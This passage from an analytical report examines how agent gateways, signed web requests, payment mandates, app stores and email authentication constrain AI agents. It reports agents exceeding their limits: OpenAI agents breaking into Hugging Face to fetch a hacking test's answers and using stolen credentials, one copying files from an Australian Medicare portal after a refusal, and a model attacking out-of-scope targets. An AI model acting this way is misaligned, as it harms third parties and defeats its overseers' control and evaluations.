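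Rules of this kind don't depend on how the model interprets an instruction. An agent that mistakes an automated reply for permission still can't send the refund if the gateway requires an approval that only staff can give. The bank can also use the gateway to cut off a misbehaving agent at once, whichever company made the model. AISI's response to its July incident suggests how fast this can be. It terminated all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but took days to work out everything the agents had done.

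A gateway can inspect only the traffic that passes through it. Tools on the same machine as the harness may bypass it, and a model provider that offers its own web search may run the search on its own machines and return only the results. Settings can also be wrong. Help Net Security reports that when Claude models broke into three organisations during Anthropic's own tests, a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the open internet.

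A message can also cause harm through its meaning without breaking any rule. If the agent politely tells a customer that she has no right to dispute a payment when she does, a filter for card numbers and forbidden words will let the message through. The bank could have another model read every answer, but that model would also make mistakes and need its own testing.

The bank's log would also be missing the reasoning behind the model's action, because ordinary customers don't get access to the model's full reasoning. Souly and colleagues could read Astra's, in which it considered whether its targets were in scope and sometimes attacked even after deciding they were not.

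### Safety as a property of the system

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that nobody can judge a model's safety without considering how it is used. In their main example, phishing, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketing campaign from a fraud, because the sender may add the harmful link later. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, such as in filters that scan incoming email.

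The reversed rankings of Astra and Sol support the view that safety belongs to the whole system, since the same model looked careful in one test and reckless in another. But in AISI's results, the three models behaved very differently in identical surroundings. The model is therefore still one of the system's most important parts, and an operator that replaces it has a different system to test.

The practical objection is that many operators can't do this work. The bank has testers and a large store of old conversations to replay. A small credit union with 2,000 conversations a month has neither, and the same swap would save it only €80 a month. If a decent round of tests costs €4,000, the bank recovers the money in two weeks and the credit union in just over four years. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would turn up at the credit union about once every five months, too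 rarely to reveal a pattern. Customers would also bear part of the harm, so the credit union has less reason to pay to prevent it. Many companies don't think the work is theirs at all. In National Law Review's guide, a general counsel reports frequently hearing that a company which only buys AI can leave the Act to its vendor.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about where to look for harm, but that doesn't mean every operator should look for it. A vendor that sells the same agent to 500 credit unions could test a new model once, for €8 per credit union. The credit unions would give up choosing their own model, and the vendor would be responsible for testing the one it chose. The EU already does roughly this for high-risk systems by putting most duties on the provider.

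This doesn't help small firms that assemble their own agents from open tools. Many will rely on whatever refusals and classifiers come with the model, which is a good reason for providers to keep improving both. A firm whose router has three models on its fallback list would have to test all three, including the one that answers only when the other two are down.

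## Websites and services that must recognise agents

An operator knows when it has changed its agent's model. The people running the websites and services the agent contacts usually don't know which model or operator is behind it, and often can't tell that the visitor is an agent at all. But a request has to reach a service before it can do harm there, so rejecting a bad request protects the service whichever model produced it.

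### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production systems over a weekend. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. The attacker reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face closed the way in, replaced the credentials and told law enforcement. It had a log of more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was behind them.

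OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI (2026) explained that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model had been taking an internal test of hacking ability, with their refusals reduced, and had gone to Hugging Face for the test's answers. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

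The other break-in took much longer to come to light. In mid-June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. After it was refused certain data, it got into an old Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the social services agency, and copied unpublished statistics and internal files. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed this on 11 August, while reviewing what its models had done in training. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing a general address for reporting security flaws.

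The government therefore heard about the files about twelve weeks after the agent copied them, and a month after OpenAI knew. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts later made public showed delays in Canberra too. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident about two weeks after the email. He said that nobody believed the agent had reached personal information "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

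Hugging Face detected and stopped its attacker within days, without knowing which model it faced. The Australian government seems to have depended on an email from OpenAI. OpenAI was able to notify it, though slowly, because it had both trained the model and run the agent, so it had the records and could search them. If a small operator had been running an open-weight model, the government might not have been notified.

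Australia plans to make AI companies report immediately when a model acts out of control. According to Infobae, the announcement set no deadlines or penalties and didn't define "out of control". OpenAI supports mandatory disclosure. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that real-time monitoring had let the company warn New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. A reporting duty helps when companies monitor their own agents, but not when an operator keeps no logs or wants to stay hidden.

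### Signed requests

A web request normally carries a user-agent string, a line of text meant to identify the software, but the sender can write anything there. A website can also check the network address a request comes from, but this may not identify the agent, because many agents run on the same rented cloud machines and some run in a browser on the user's own computer.

The Web Bot Auth proposals, which engineers began drafting in 2025 at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many of the internet's technical standards, replace the line of text with a cryptographic signature. They build on an existing standard for signing web messages. Suppose the property company's agent books repairs through the heating firm's website instead of an MCP server:

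1. The property company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a directory on its own web domain.
2. When the agent requests a page, the company's software adds a signature to the request. Beside it go the address of the directory, the identity of the key, the times at which the signature begins and expires, and a list of the parts of the request that it covers.
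3. The heating firm's website, or a security company that filters its traffic, gets the public key from the directory.
4. It checks that the signature matches the parts it covers, that it was made for this website, and that it hasn't expired.
5. The website applies its own rules. It might show free slots to everyone and accept bookings only from operators it knows.

If the check succeeds, the heating firm knows that somebody with the property company's private key signed a request to this website within the stated period. It doesn't know whether any tenant wanted the visit, or which one, or which model chose the slot, since the company would use the same key after switching models. If the signature covers only the website's name, a thief who copied it could attach it to a different request to the same website until it expired, so a careful operator would also sign the page address and the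 content. A one-time number in the signature lets the website reject a signature it has already received.

A signature also doesn't show that an operator is trustworthy, because anyone can buy a domain and publish a key. It is useful because the website can keep a record of how each key has been used. With signed requests, the saboteur's forty false bookings would all carry one operator's name, and the heating firm could stop accepting them after the second or third wasted journey. The saboteur could buy new domains, but the firm could slow this down by limiting each unfamiliar operator to one open booking.

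If the operator's gateway signs all outgoing traffic, the agent can't skip signing. If OpenAI had signed its research agents' web traffic this way, the company's name might have appeared in the Medicare portal's logs in June, provided the agent's requests went out by the normal route. The requests to Hugging Face would probably still have been unsigned, because those agents had reached the internet by a route that OpenAI didn't intend to leave open.

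### Whom the agent acts for

A service usually learns whom an agent acts for from a credential that person has delegated to it, such as the OAuth access token that MCP servers accept. If the agent carries a token from the tenant, the heating firm can limit it to what she approved, and can cancel the token without locking her out. An agent that uses the tenant's password gets all her permissions and looks the same as her to the firm.

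In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that today's tools were designed for people using websites and leave gaps when agents deal with each other. OAuth identifies the client application. TLS, the encryption behind secure web addresses, ties a key to a domain name but doesn't show who built the agent, what code it runs or who authorised its deployment. They propose an identity card with separate signatures for the developer, the code, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. Permissions could only shrink as they passed down the chain, so an operator couldn't grant an agent more than its developer's card allowed.

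This would tell a service much more than a single signature, but the model isn't one of the four items. An operator might be able to replace it under the same card unless the record of code or setting included it. *InterSAGE* is a design without published performance tests or experience of real use. A heating firm would have to trust whoever issued the cards, and small firms would need somebody to do the checking for them.

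### Signed permission to pay

Proof of the customer's wishes matters most in payments, because someone has to bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, the customer signs a digital authorisation called a mandate. She approves an exact basket that the shop has also signed if she is present, or signs her instructions and limits in advance if she isn't.

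Suppose the property company lets its agent buy a thermostat for up to £80 by Friday. The agent finds one for £74, and the shop signs the offer. The shop or its payment processor can check that the offer falls within the company's instructions, and the card network and the bank that issued the card can receive a signed record that an agent made the purchase. If a poisoned product page persuades the agent to order three, the £222 total exceeds the limit and the payment should fail, but a £74 thermostat that doesn't fit the boiler would still pass.

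Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, also from 2025, covers the earlier step, in which a shop checks that a visitor is an approved agent and not a malicious bot. It uses the same kind of request signature as Web Bot Auth. A card network already decides which shops and banks can take part, so it can also refuse agents that break its rules. It is independent of the model provider and the operator, and neither can change the bank's decision by switching models.

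The bank cannot intervene when no money moves. The Medicare portal's files and the forty false bookings were all free. The heating firm could change that by charging a £25 deposit for each booking and refunding it when the engineer finds a real fault. Forty false bookings would then cost the saboteur £1,000, while an honest tenant would lose only a little time.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important legal dispute about recognising agents concerns an agent that shops under its user's own login. In 2025 Perplexity, an AI start-up, released a web browser called Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon. Judge Milan Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the browser runs on the user's computer, and that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Amazon had told the company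 before and after the launch that Perplexity's agents weren't welcome. Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would have disclosed the assistant and allowed Amazon to block it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. Amazon relied on a 2016 ruling in Facebook's favour, which held that a platform can withdraw a company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company.

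The district court found the question close but sided with Amazon. On 9 March 2026 it ordered Perplexity to temporarily stop the assistant's purchases (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order about a week later (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

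On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. The hacking law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and Smith wrote that the user had accessed Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's own servers never communicated with Amazon's. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for using the assistant. He ruled narrowly, leaving open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, or under the same law if it controlled the assistant more closely. He added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

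Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

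Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had dismissed some of the claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). There is no final judgment yet on whether Perplexity broke any law, and for now it can keep shopping for its users.

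### Agents that don't identify themselves

Amazon's complaint illustrates the obvious weakness of agent identity: an agent with something to hide will not sign its requests. It can pose as a person, and convincingly if it has a real customer's login. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents used other people's exposed credentials on four further services, where the requests would have appeared to come from genuine accounts.

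A service can still let visitors who don't identify themselves read public pages, but require a signed request, a login or a deposit before they book, buy or download in bulk. This works for a heating firm, but a government portal has to serve citizens who will never own a signing key. For such services, ordinary security defences matter more. Hugging Face, for example, fixed the flaws that let the agents in, and the fixes work equally well against human attackers and agents running on any model.

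Defenders may also need to switch models when they use AI to respond to an attack. When Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyse the attacker's log, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack material. Hugging Face then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model. Being able to switch models helped the victim in this case, and running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

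Whether ordinary agents identify themselves depends on how websites treat the ones that do. If, to use invented numbers, websites block 60% of a shopping agent's declared visits and detect 30% of its concealed ones, the agent succeeds on 40% of declared visits and 70% of concealed ones. Its maker then has a reason to be open only if websites start admitting more than 70% of declared agents, or if getting caught does the maker more harm than losing the visit. Amazon's lawsuit was an attempt to increase that harm. Since August, the hacking law has looked like a poor way to do so, at least when the software runs on the user's own computer.

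### Safety as a reason to keep rivals out

Amazon had been making its own AI agents since 2025, so it had a commercial reason to block Perplexity's. The Indian Express reported in *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* that Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to protect Amazon's advertising, which an AI agent never looks at. The digital-rights group EFF, which supported Perplexity in a joint brief, says large companies too often use the hacking law to bully newcomers.

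The court record gives this some support. Amazon claimed security risks, but Smith found the evidence weak. Only one of the cyber risks in its expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. The other harm Amazon described included the chance that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which is a reason for customers to be careful but hardly a security problem.

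Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, in September after Meta refused to remove Amazon's shop from it. According to Constantin, Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use the details without seeing them. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's refusal. The comparison is fair as far as identification goes, but it is weaker for a shop as large as Amazon, because a customer whose chosen assistant is blocked there loses far more than a customer whose delivery app can't order from one restaurant.

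If Amazon enforces its terms, it will have to do so partly against its own customers, because those customers accepted them. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling, but the blog's owner, Eric Goldman, comments that it leaves those customers exposed to legal claims. He also thinks websites need some power to deny access so they can fend off attacks, but predicts that they "will overclaim any legally backed prerogative they have".

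One way to tell a safety rule from a commercial one is to ask whether a rival's agent could satisfy it. A website can require every agent to sign its requests, stay under a set number of visits a minute and use a limited token in place of the customer's password. Perplexity's agents and Amazon's own could both meet those conditions. A rule that excludes every outside agent, regardless of behaviour, would keep out some dangerous ones but give honest ones no reason to identify themselves.

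## App stores: central review against open installation

Amazon can turn agents away from its shop, but it can't decide which software its customers run on their phones, although Apple and Google largely can. Apple must approve every iPhone app, while Android has long let people install apps from almost anywhere and Google scans for malware in the background. The two systems have recently become more alike. Since 2024, EU law has required Apple to allow other app stores, and in September 2026 Google began requiring some developers who don't use its store to register with it.

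### How an app gets onto an iPhone

Suppose the heating firm wants tenants to book repairs through its own app.

1. The firm joins Apple's developer programme, which ties the app to an account that Apple can close.
2. It submits the app. Apple's software and human reviewers check it against guidelines on security, privacy, content and payments.
3. Apple signs the approved app cryptographically. According to SC Media, an iPhone app needs this review and signature whether it comes from the App Store or a rival.
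4. Tenants download the app from the App Store, which in most countries is the only store they can use.
5. If the app later turns out to be harmful, Apple can withdraw it and close the firm's account. If it contains known malware, Apple can also stop installed copies from opening.

The other steps are hard to avoid because the phone itself enforces the signature. An operator who loses one model provider can usually find another, but a developer whom Apple expels loses nearly all iPhone customers. Apple now allows other stores in the EU and, to comply with a new law, in Japan (Apple, 2025). It has announced similar changes in Brazil after an agreement with the competition regulator (Apple, 2026).

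Reviewers see only the version that the developer submits. Some developers get a puzzle game or a calculator approved and then change it to defraud its users. Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps for this in 2025.

### What Apple's counts measure

Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company's reviewers evaluated more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million, or about 22%. Apple first presents the 2 million as action against people distributing malicious software, but later describes them as submissions that broke its guidelines. Apple says 443,000 violated privacy, 371,000 were spam, copies or otherwise misleading, and 22,000 had hidden features. Even if these groups don't overlap, they make up less than half of the rejections. The guidelines also include Apple's commercial rules, so some of the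 others may have been harmless apps that took payments in ways Apple doesn't allow.

The $2.2 billion covers suspicious payments, including those made with stolen cards, so it is weak evidence of how well Apple reviews apps.

Apple earns commission in its store and has argued for years that opening the iPhone would endanger users, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. It doesn't report how many harmful apps its reviewers approved, which is the number needed to test its review. The 59,000 removals are the closest figure, but they cover one kind of trick and only the apps that Apple caught. Outsiders would struggle to measure this themselves, because iPhone apps are compiled programs and only Apple has the full record of what its reviewers approved and later regretted. Koi, by contrast, could audit every skill on ClawHub because anyone could download the whole catalogue, most of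 it plain text.

### Scanning on Android

Android users can get apps from Google Play, from their phone maker's store, or directly from a website, which is known as sideloading. Google reviews the apps in its store much as Apple does. Google says it blocked more than 1.75 million rule-breaking apps from Google Play in 2025, down from 2.36 million in 2024, and banned over 80,000 developer accounts in 2025.

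Google says the 2025 figures show that its protections discourage bad actors. The fall of about a quarter fits that explanation, but it could also mean that reviewers missed more harmful apps or that Google changed what it counts. Apple presents a large number of rejections as a success. Without knowing how many harmful apps developers submitted, nobody can tell whether a higher or a lower count is better.

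For apps from outside Google Play, Google relies on Play Protect, which scans apps from any source. In 2025 it identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside the store, and either warned the user or blocked the app. In 185 markets, Play Protect also blocks some apps that come from a browser or messaging app and ask for permissions that fraudsters often abuse. Google says this blocked 266 million installation attempts in 2025. Users can't switch Play Protect off during a phone call, because scammers try to talk their victims into doing so.

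### Malware inside and outside Google Play

*A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, August 2025) reported that Google had found over 50 times more malware from internet sideloading than on Google Play. By March 2026 the figure had risen to over 90 times, according to Google's *Android developer verification* (2026). Google published both figures to justify new rules for developers who distribute apps outside its store, and it profits when people use that store.

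Sideloading is plausibly riskier, since a scammer has good reason to avoid a store with reviewers. But the size of the difference is unclear, because neither post explains whether Google compared total numbers of malicious apps or rates per installation. If 90 is a ratio of totals, Google Play supplies about one in 91 malicious apps. If it is a ratio of rates, and people install 20 times as many apps from Google Play as from elsewhere (an invented figure), Google Play accounts for 20 of every 110 malicious installations, or 18%. Banning sideloading would then do less than the headline suggests.

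Google can also count only the malware its tools recognise, so an app that gets past both the reviewers and the scanner is missing from both sides of the comparison. The rise from 50 to 90 is also weak evidence of a growing threat, because it could reflect more malware outside the store, less inside it, or a different method.

### Google's developer verification

Frey compares the new rule, developer verification, to an airport identity check, which is separate from bag screening. A developer pays $25 and provides a government identity document, according to UA.News' *Google to verify Android app developers worldwide from January 2027*. The developer also registers each app with Google. Google doesn't review what these apps do, but it can connect a malicious app to a person, which ClawHub can't, and make it harder for that person to release another.

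Google's developer verification rule started more narrowly than planned. Frey had announced that from September 2026 it would cover any app installed on certified phones in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but when it took effect on 30 September, it covered only participating stores. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) lists seven, including Google Play and the stores of Samsung and Xiaomi. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google will extend the rule worldwide from January 2027 and, over several months, to every source of apps. UA.News gives 1 March 2027 as the expected date for full operation.

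As of late November 2026, the check doesn't yet cover apps that people download from websites, which Google says is the source with the most malware. It is too early to say whether the check reduces fraud.

Only certified phones, which come with Google's services, will enforce Android developer verification. F-Droid, an open-source app store, says these phones make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, as reported in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

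People can still install unregistered apps, either from a computer with ADB, a developer tool, or on the phone itself. *Google Rolling Out Android Sideloading Restrictions Globally In January 2027* gives the steps for the phone. The user turns on the developer settings and allows apps from unverified developers, the phone checks that nobody is forcing the user to do this, and the user then waits 24 hours.

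Students and hobbyists can skip the fee and the identity document if they share their apps with at most 50 devices. A scammer who wanted to reach 10,000 phones this way would need 200 accounts, which is possible but inconvenient.

Cybernews' *Google faces backlash over Android lockdown plans* reports that more than 318,500 people had signed a petition against the rule. Keep Android Open, the campaign behind the protests, objects that developers will have to register even to share an app with friends. Its best argument seems to be that Google delivers the bypass through its own services and not through Android itself, so it could change or remove the bypass at any time. Google says that registered apps already account for over 99% of installations, so the rule will affect few users directly, but those who rely on unregistered apps will depend on Google keeping the bypass.

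### Notarisation in the EU

Before 2024, Apple's review both kept dangerous apps off iPhones and decided what the only app store would offer. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, forced Apple to separate the two roles. People in the EU can now install apps from other stores or from some developers' websites, but every app must still pass notarisation, a baseline check by Apple.

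Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* describes what notarisation requires of iOS apps. An app must work, and it must describe its developer, abilities and costs accurately. It can't promote physical harm, spread malware or collect private data without the user's knowledge. Apps for the App Store have to pass the same check and also follow Apple's rules on content and commerce. *iOS Notarization's Human Review* points out that people as well as software do the checking, whereas notarisation on the Mac is a quick automated check.

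This means Europeans can install apps that Apple refuses to sell. Apple bans file-sharing apps from the App Store, for example, but iDrop News' *Think EU App Stores Break Apple's Control?* notes that the notarisation rules don't ban them.

However, Apple still has considerable control over the market. It signs every app, authorises every rival store and takes a share of digital sales. To run a store, a company must meet at least one of several conditions, such as a stock market listing, money from an established venture capital firm, or a bank's letter of credit for $1 million.

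Some critics think notarisation itself goes too far. The DMA allows Apple to restrict other stores only where this is strictly necessary and proportionate, for instance to protect the integrity of the phone. The free-expression charity ARTICLE 19 and the German civil rights group GFF asked the European Commission to investigate the notarisation system (ARTICLE 19, *Apple's Business Terms Restrict the Ability of Business and End Users*, 2025). They argue that "integrity" means freedom from unauthorised tampering and doesn't extend to privacy, safety or trust in general.

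On that reading, Apple would have no role in checking whether an app states its costs honestly. But a fake heating app can take €200 from a tenant without harming her phone. Another store could do that check instead, but an app installed from a website doesn't go through a store. Apple (2026) uses this argument for keeping notarisation everywhere, warning that a dishonest developer could harm people for a long time before anyone noticed, but it gives no example.

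### What has happened in the EU

Apple has been in dispute with the Commission for much of the time since 2024. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple for restricting how developers could direct customers to offers outside the App Store. SCL's *European Commission issues Apple with fine under Digital Markets Act* reports that the Commission also took the preliminary view that Apple's terms for rival distribution broke the law. Apple risked further penalties of more than €50 million a day if it didn't change its practices, according to The Star's *EU 'welcomes' Apple steps to comply with digital rules* (2026).

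In August 2026 Apple announced new terms, effective 1 October, that replaced a per-installation fee on very widely used apps with a 5% commission on digital sales outside the App Store. Developers of free apps with no sales therefore pay nothing. Apple also made it easier to qualify to run an app store.

The Commission welcomed the changes. KNTS's *EU welcomes Apple's new App Store terms, Epic calls them junk fees* reports that Epic Games, a game maker that has fought Apple's fees for years, says the changes still break the law. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* criticises the Commission for accepting a compromise and notes that it never imposed the daily penalties.

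There is still little public evidence on whether the new channels have made iPhones less safe. Apple's *Update on apps distributed in the European Union* claimed that the DMA would weaken the company's ability to detect and act against malicious apps. But Apple's August announcement contains no count of harmful apps from rival stores, although a high count would have supported that claim.

### What the closed model costs

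The table shows Apple's share of a €10 digital sale for each route under its new EU terms. The lower rate applies to small businesses and most long-running subscriptions.

| Route | Apple's check | Standard share | Lower share |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Store, payment through Apple | Full review | €2.60 | €1.50 |
| App Store, another payment company inside the app | Full review | €2.00 | €1.00 |
| App Store, link to an outside shop | Full review | €1.50 | €1.00 |
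| Another store or the developer's website | Notarisation | €0.50 | – |

Apple says its commissions pay for developer tools, payments, distribution and much else, as well as safety. That may be true, but the first row of the table is hard to defend on safety alone, because the last row shows that Apple checks apps for malware on either route.

Control over the store also gives Apple power over competitors. ARTICLE 19 recounts that the US Department of Justice sued Apple in 2024, alleging that it had used its guidelines to block apps that host mini programs (small apps inside a larger one). An app that hosts them could become a rival to the App Store. ARTICLE 19 adds that Apple doesn't hold its own apps to the same rules.

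Governments can use this power too. In July 2025, users couldn't download iTorrent, a file-sharing app, from the EU store AltStore PAL because Apple had withdrawn its notarisation. 9to5Mac's *Torrent app unavailable at AltStore PAL following apparent notarization revocation by Apple* explains that this blocks an app's distribution and use even outside the App Store. According to TorrentFreak's *Apple Revokes EU Distribution Rights for Torrent Client*, Apple said only after the site had published the story that it had acted to comply with "government sanctions-related rules in various jurisdictions". TorrentFreak adds that the developer reportedly had a Russian developer account.

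The case shows that a baseline safety check can be used to enforce laws unrelated to safety. It doesn't show that Apple used sanctions as an excuse to remove a kind of app it dislikes. Apple named no government or specific order, so it may have applied sanctions law on its own initiative. A government that wants an app gone from iPhones needs to persuade or compel only Apple, and users can't install the app from somewhere else. On Android they still can, although from 2027 a government might similarly press Google to cancel a developer's registration.

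### Agents without a phone maker

Nobody controls an agent on a rented server the way Apple controls iPhone apps. The server runs whatever the operator installs, with no signature required. The cloud company could close the account, but another company would probably rent the operator a server the same day. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of Apple's power through their reviewed tool directories, but only inside their own products.

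Apple controls less of an agent than of an ordinary app, even on an iPhone. Its notarisation rules prohibit apps from downloading executable code, but an agent app doesn't need to, because its model can run on the provider's machines and its tools on MCP servers. Reviewers may therefore see little more than a chat window, and the developer could change the model or connect a new server without altering the program that Apple signed. Apple could still withdraw the app after complaints, which no one can do with an agent on a laptop. Phone makers have much more control over the assistants built into their phones, which is why the EU is regulating rivals' access to those phones.

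Google's position is a more useful comparison than Apple's, because other companies make most Android phones. Google can impose verification on those phones because it certifies the devices that carry its services. The three companies whose models run nearly all the prominent agents also have something operators want. If all three, and not just one, refused to serve operators who hadn't proved their identity, most commercial operators would presumably register.

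A stricter version would need computers that run only harnesses with an approved signature. Whoever held the signing key could then charge operators, keep out rivals and receive orders from governments, as Apple can now. Most people would probably think these drawbacks outweigh the benefit on general-purpose computers.

The bigger problem is that app stores mainly protect phone owners from dishonest developers. Owners want this protection, and those who bypass it and install malware have usually been deceived. A 24-hour wait therefore makes sense. If a caller frightens someone into installing a fake banking app, the wait gives them a day to calm down and phone the bank.

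Honest operators face similar dangers from poisoned tools and abandoned MCP servers, and a similar approach would help them. By default, a harness could install only tools from identified publishers and make the user wait before adding any others. The delay wouldn't stop an operator who means harm, because that operator hasn't been deceived. The saboteur with the forty false bookings would wait out the 24 hours.

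## Email and web certificates: how open protocols came to be policed

No one owns email, so no one can impose a 24-hour wait on it. Anyone can run a mail server or a website, much as anyone can run an agent on a rented machine. But Gmail may now reject mail from bulk senders who ignore Google's rules, and Chrome shows a full-page warning when it doesn't trust a site's certificate. A few large companies brought about this enforcement while the underlying protocols stayed open.

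### Who sent the message

Mail servers have passed messages to each other through the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) since 1982. The sending server gives a return address, and the message has a "From" line where its author can write anything, including another person's or company's name. A receiving server could always reject a message, but the protocol gave it no reliable way to identify the sender, so it couldn't refuse a particular person or company.

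The network address a sender connects from is the one thing it can't easily fake. Volunteers and companies therefore compiled blocklists of addresses that sent spam, and mail servers refused connections from them. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) described how spammers evaded these blocklists by sending mail through botnets (networks of other people's infected computers), through webmail accounts and from hijacked blocks of addresses.

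Filters judge the message itself, for example by its wording and links. Neil Kumaran, a product manager at Google, claimed in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (2023) that Gmail's defences stop more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and block nearly 15 billion messages a day. If the rate were exactly 99.9%, some 15 million bad messages would still arrive daily, or one for every 170 of the 2.5 billion users Google reports in *Email scams surge over the holiday*. Google can't count the spam it never recognises, so the true number is probably higher.

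### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Engineers later added three standards that let a domain's owner vouch for its mail through records in the domain's public settings.

- With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for the domain.
- With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server signs each message, and receivers check the signature against a public key that the owner publishes.
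- With Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC), the owner publishes instructions for mail that fails these checks and an address for reports about it.

Suppose the heating firm emails a tenant at her Gmail address to confirm that an engineer will come on Thursday.

1. The firm's server connects to Gmail and gives a return address at the firm's domain. Gmail looks up the domain's SPF record and finds the server on the list.
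2. Gmail fetches the firm's public key and checks the DKIM signature. The check would fail if somebody had changed the signed text on the way.
3. Gmail compares the domains that passed with the domain in the "From" line, which is the one the tenant sees. DMARC requires at least one of them to match.
4. The message passes and goes on to the spam filter, which may still reject it.

Now a fraudster sends the tenant a bill for £200 in the firm's name. His server is on his own domain's list and his signature is valid for that domain, but the domain doesn't match the one in the "From" line. Gmail then generally follows the firm's DMARC policy, which may be "none", "quarantine" (treat the message as suspicious) or "reject". Under "none", the bill may still reach her. According to APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024), receivers can also send reports to the domain's owner,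 usually once a day, so the firm may learn that somebody is using its name. But if the fraudster buys a domain that resembles the firm's and sets it up properly, his bill passes all three checks.

These standards therefore do little to show whether a message is honest. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) found that 10.4% of phishing emails in a large sample from January 2020 passed DMARC, and that fewer than half of the clean emails did. Authentication was the least useful feature for telling phishing emails from clean ones.

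Part of the trouble was that many legitimate senders hadn't set up their authentication records. Suppose 45% of legitimate mail passed authentication. Then 55% of it failed, compared with about 90% of phishing, so a failure raised the odds that a message was phishing only 1.6-fold. If 95% of legitimate mail passed and phishing failed as often as before, a failure would raise those odds 18-fold. Phishers would surely respond by authenticating more of their mail, but they would then have to use domains that receivers can learn to distrust.

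Honest senders had little reason to adopt the standards quickly, though. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) cites surveys that found SPF records on about 37% of the million most popular sites in an early count and 54.1% in a later one. Adoption rose faster where it was required. In 2017 the US government told its civilian agencies to adopt all three standards and have forged mail rejected, and their use of DMARC rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026).

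### The bulk-sender rules of 2024

Google and Yahoo have no authority over the world's email senders, but they can refuse their mail. In October 2023 they announced rules for bulk senders, which took effect in February 2024. Microsoft began enforcing similar rules in May 2025, according to Verkh's *Google and Yahoo Sender Requirements 2026*.

Google defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Bulk senders must set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and the domain in the "From" line must match a domain that passes SPF or DKIM. They must let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click. They should also keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.1%, and never let it reach 0.3%.

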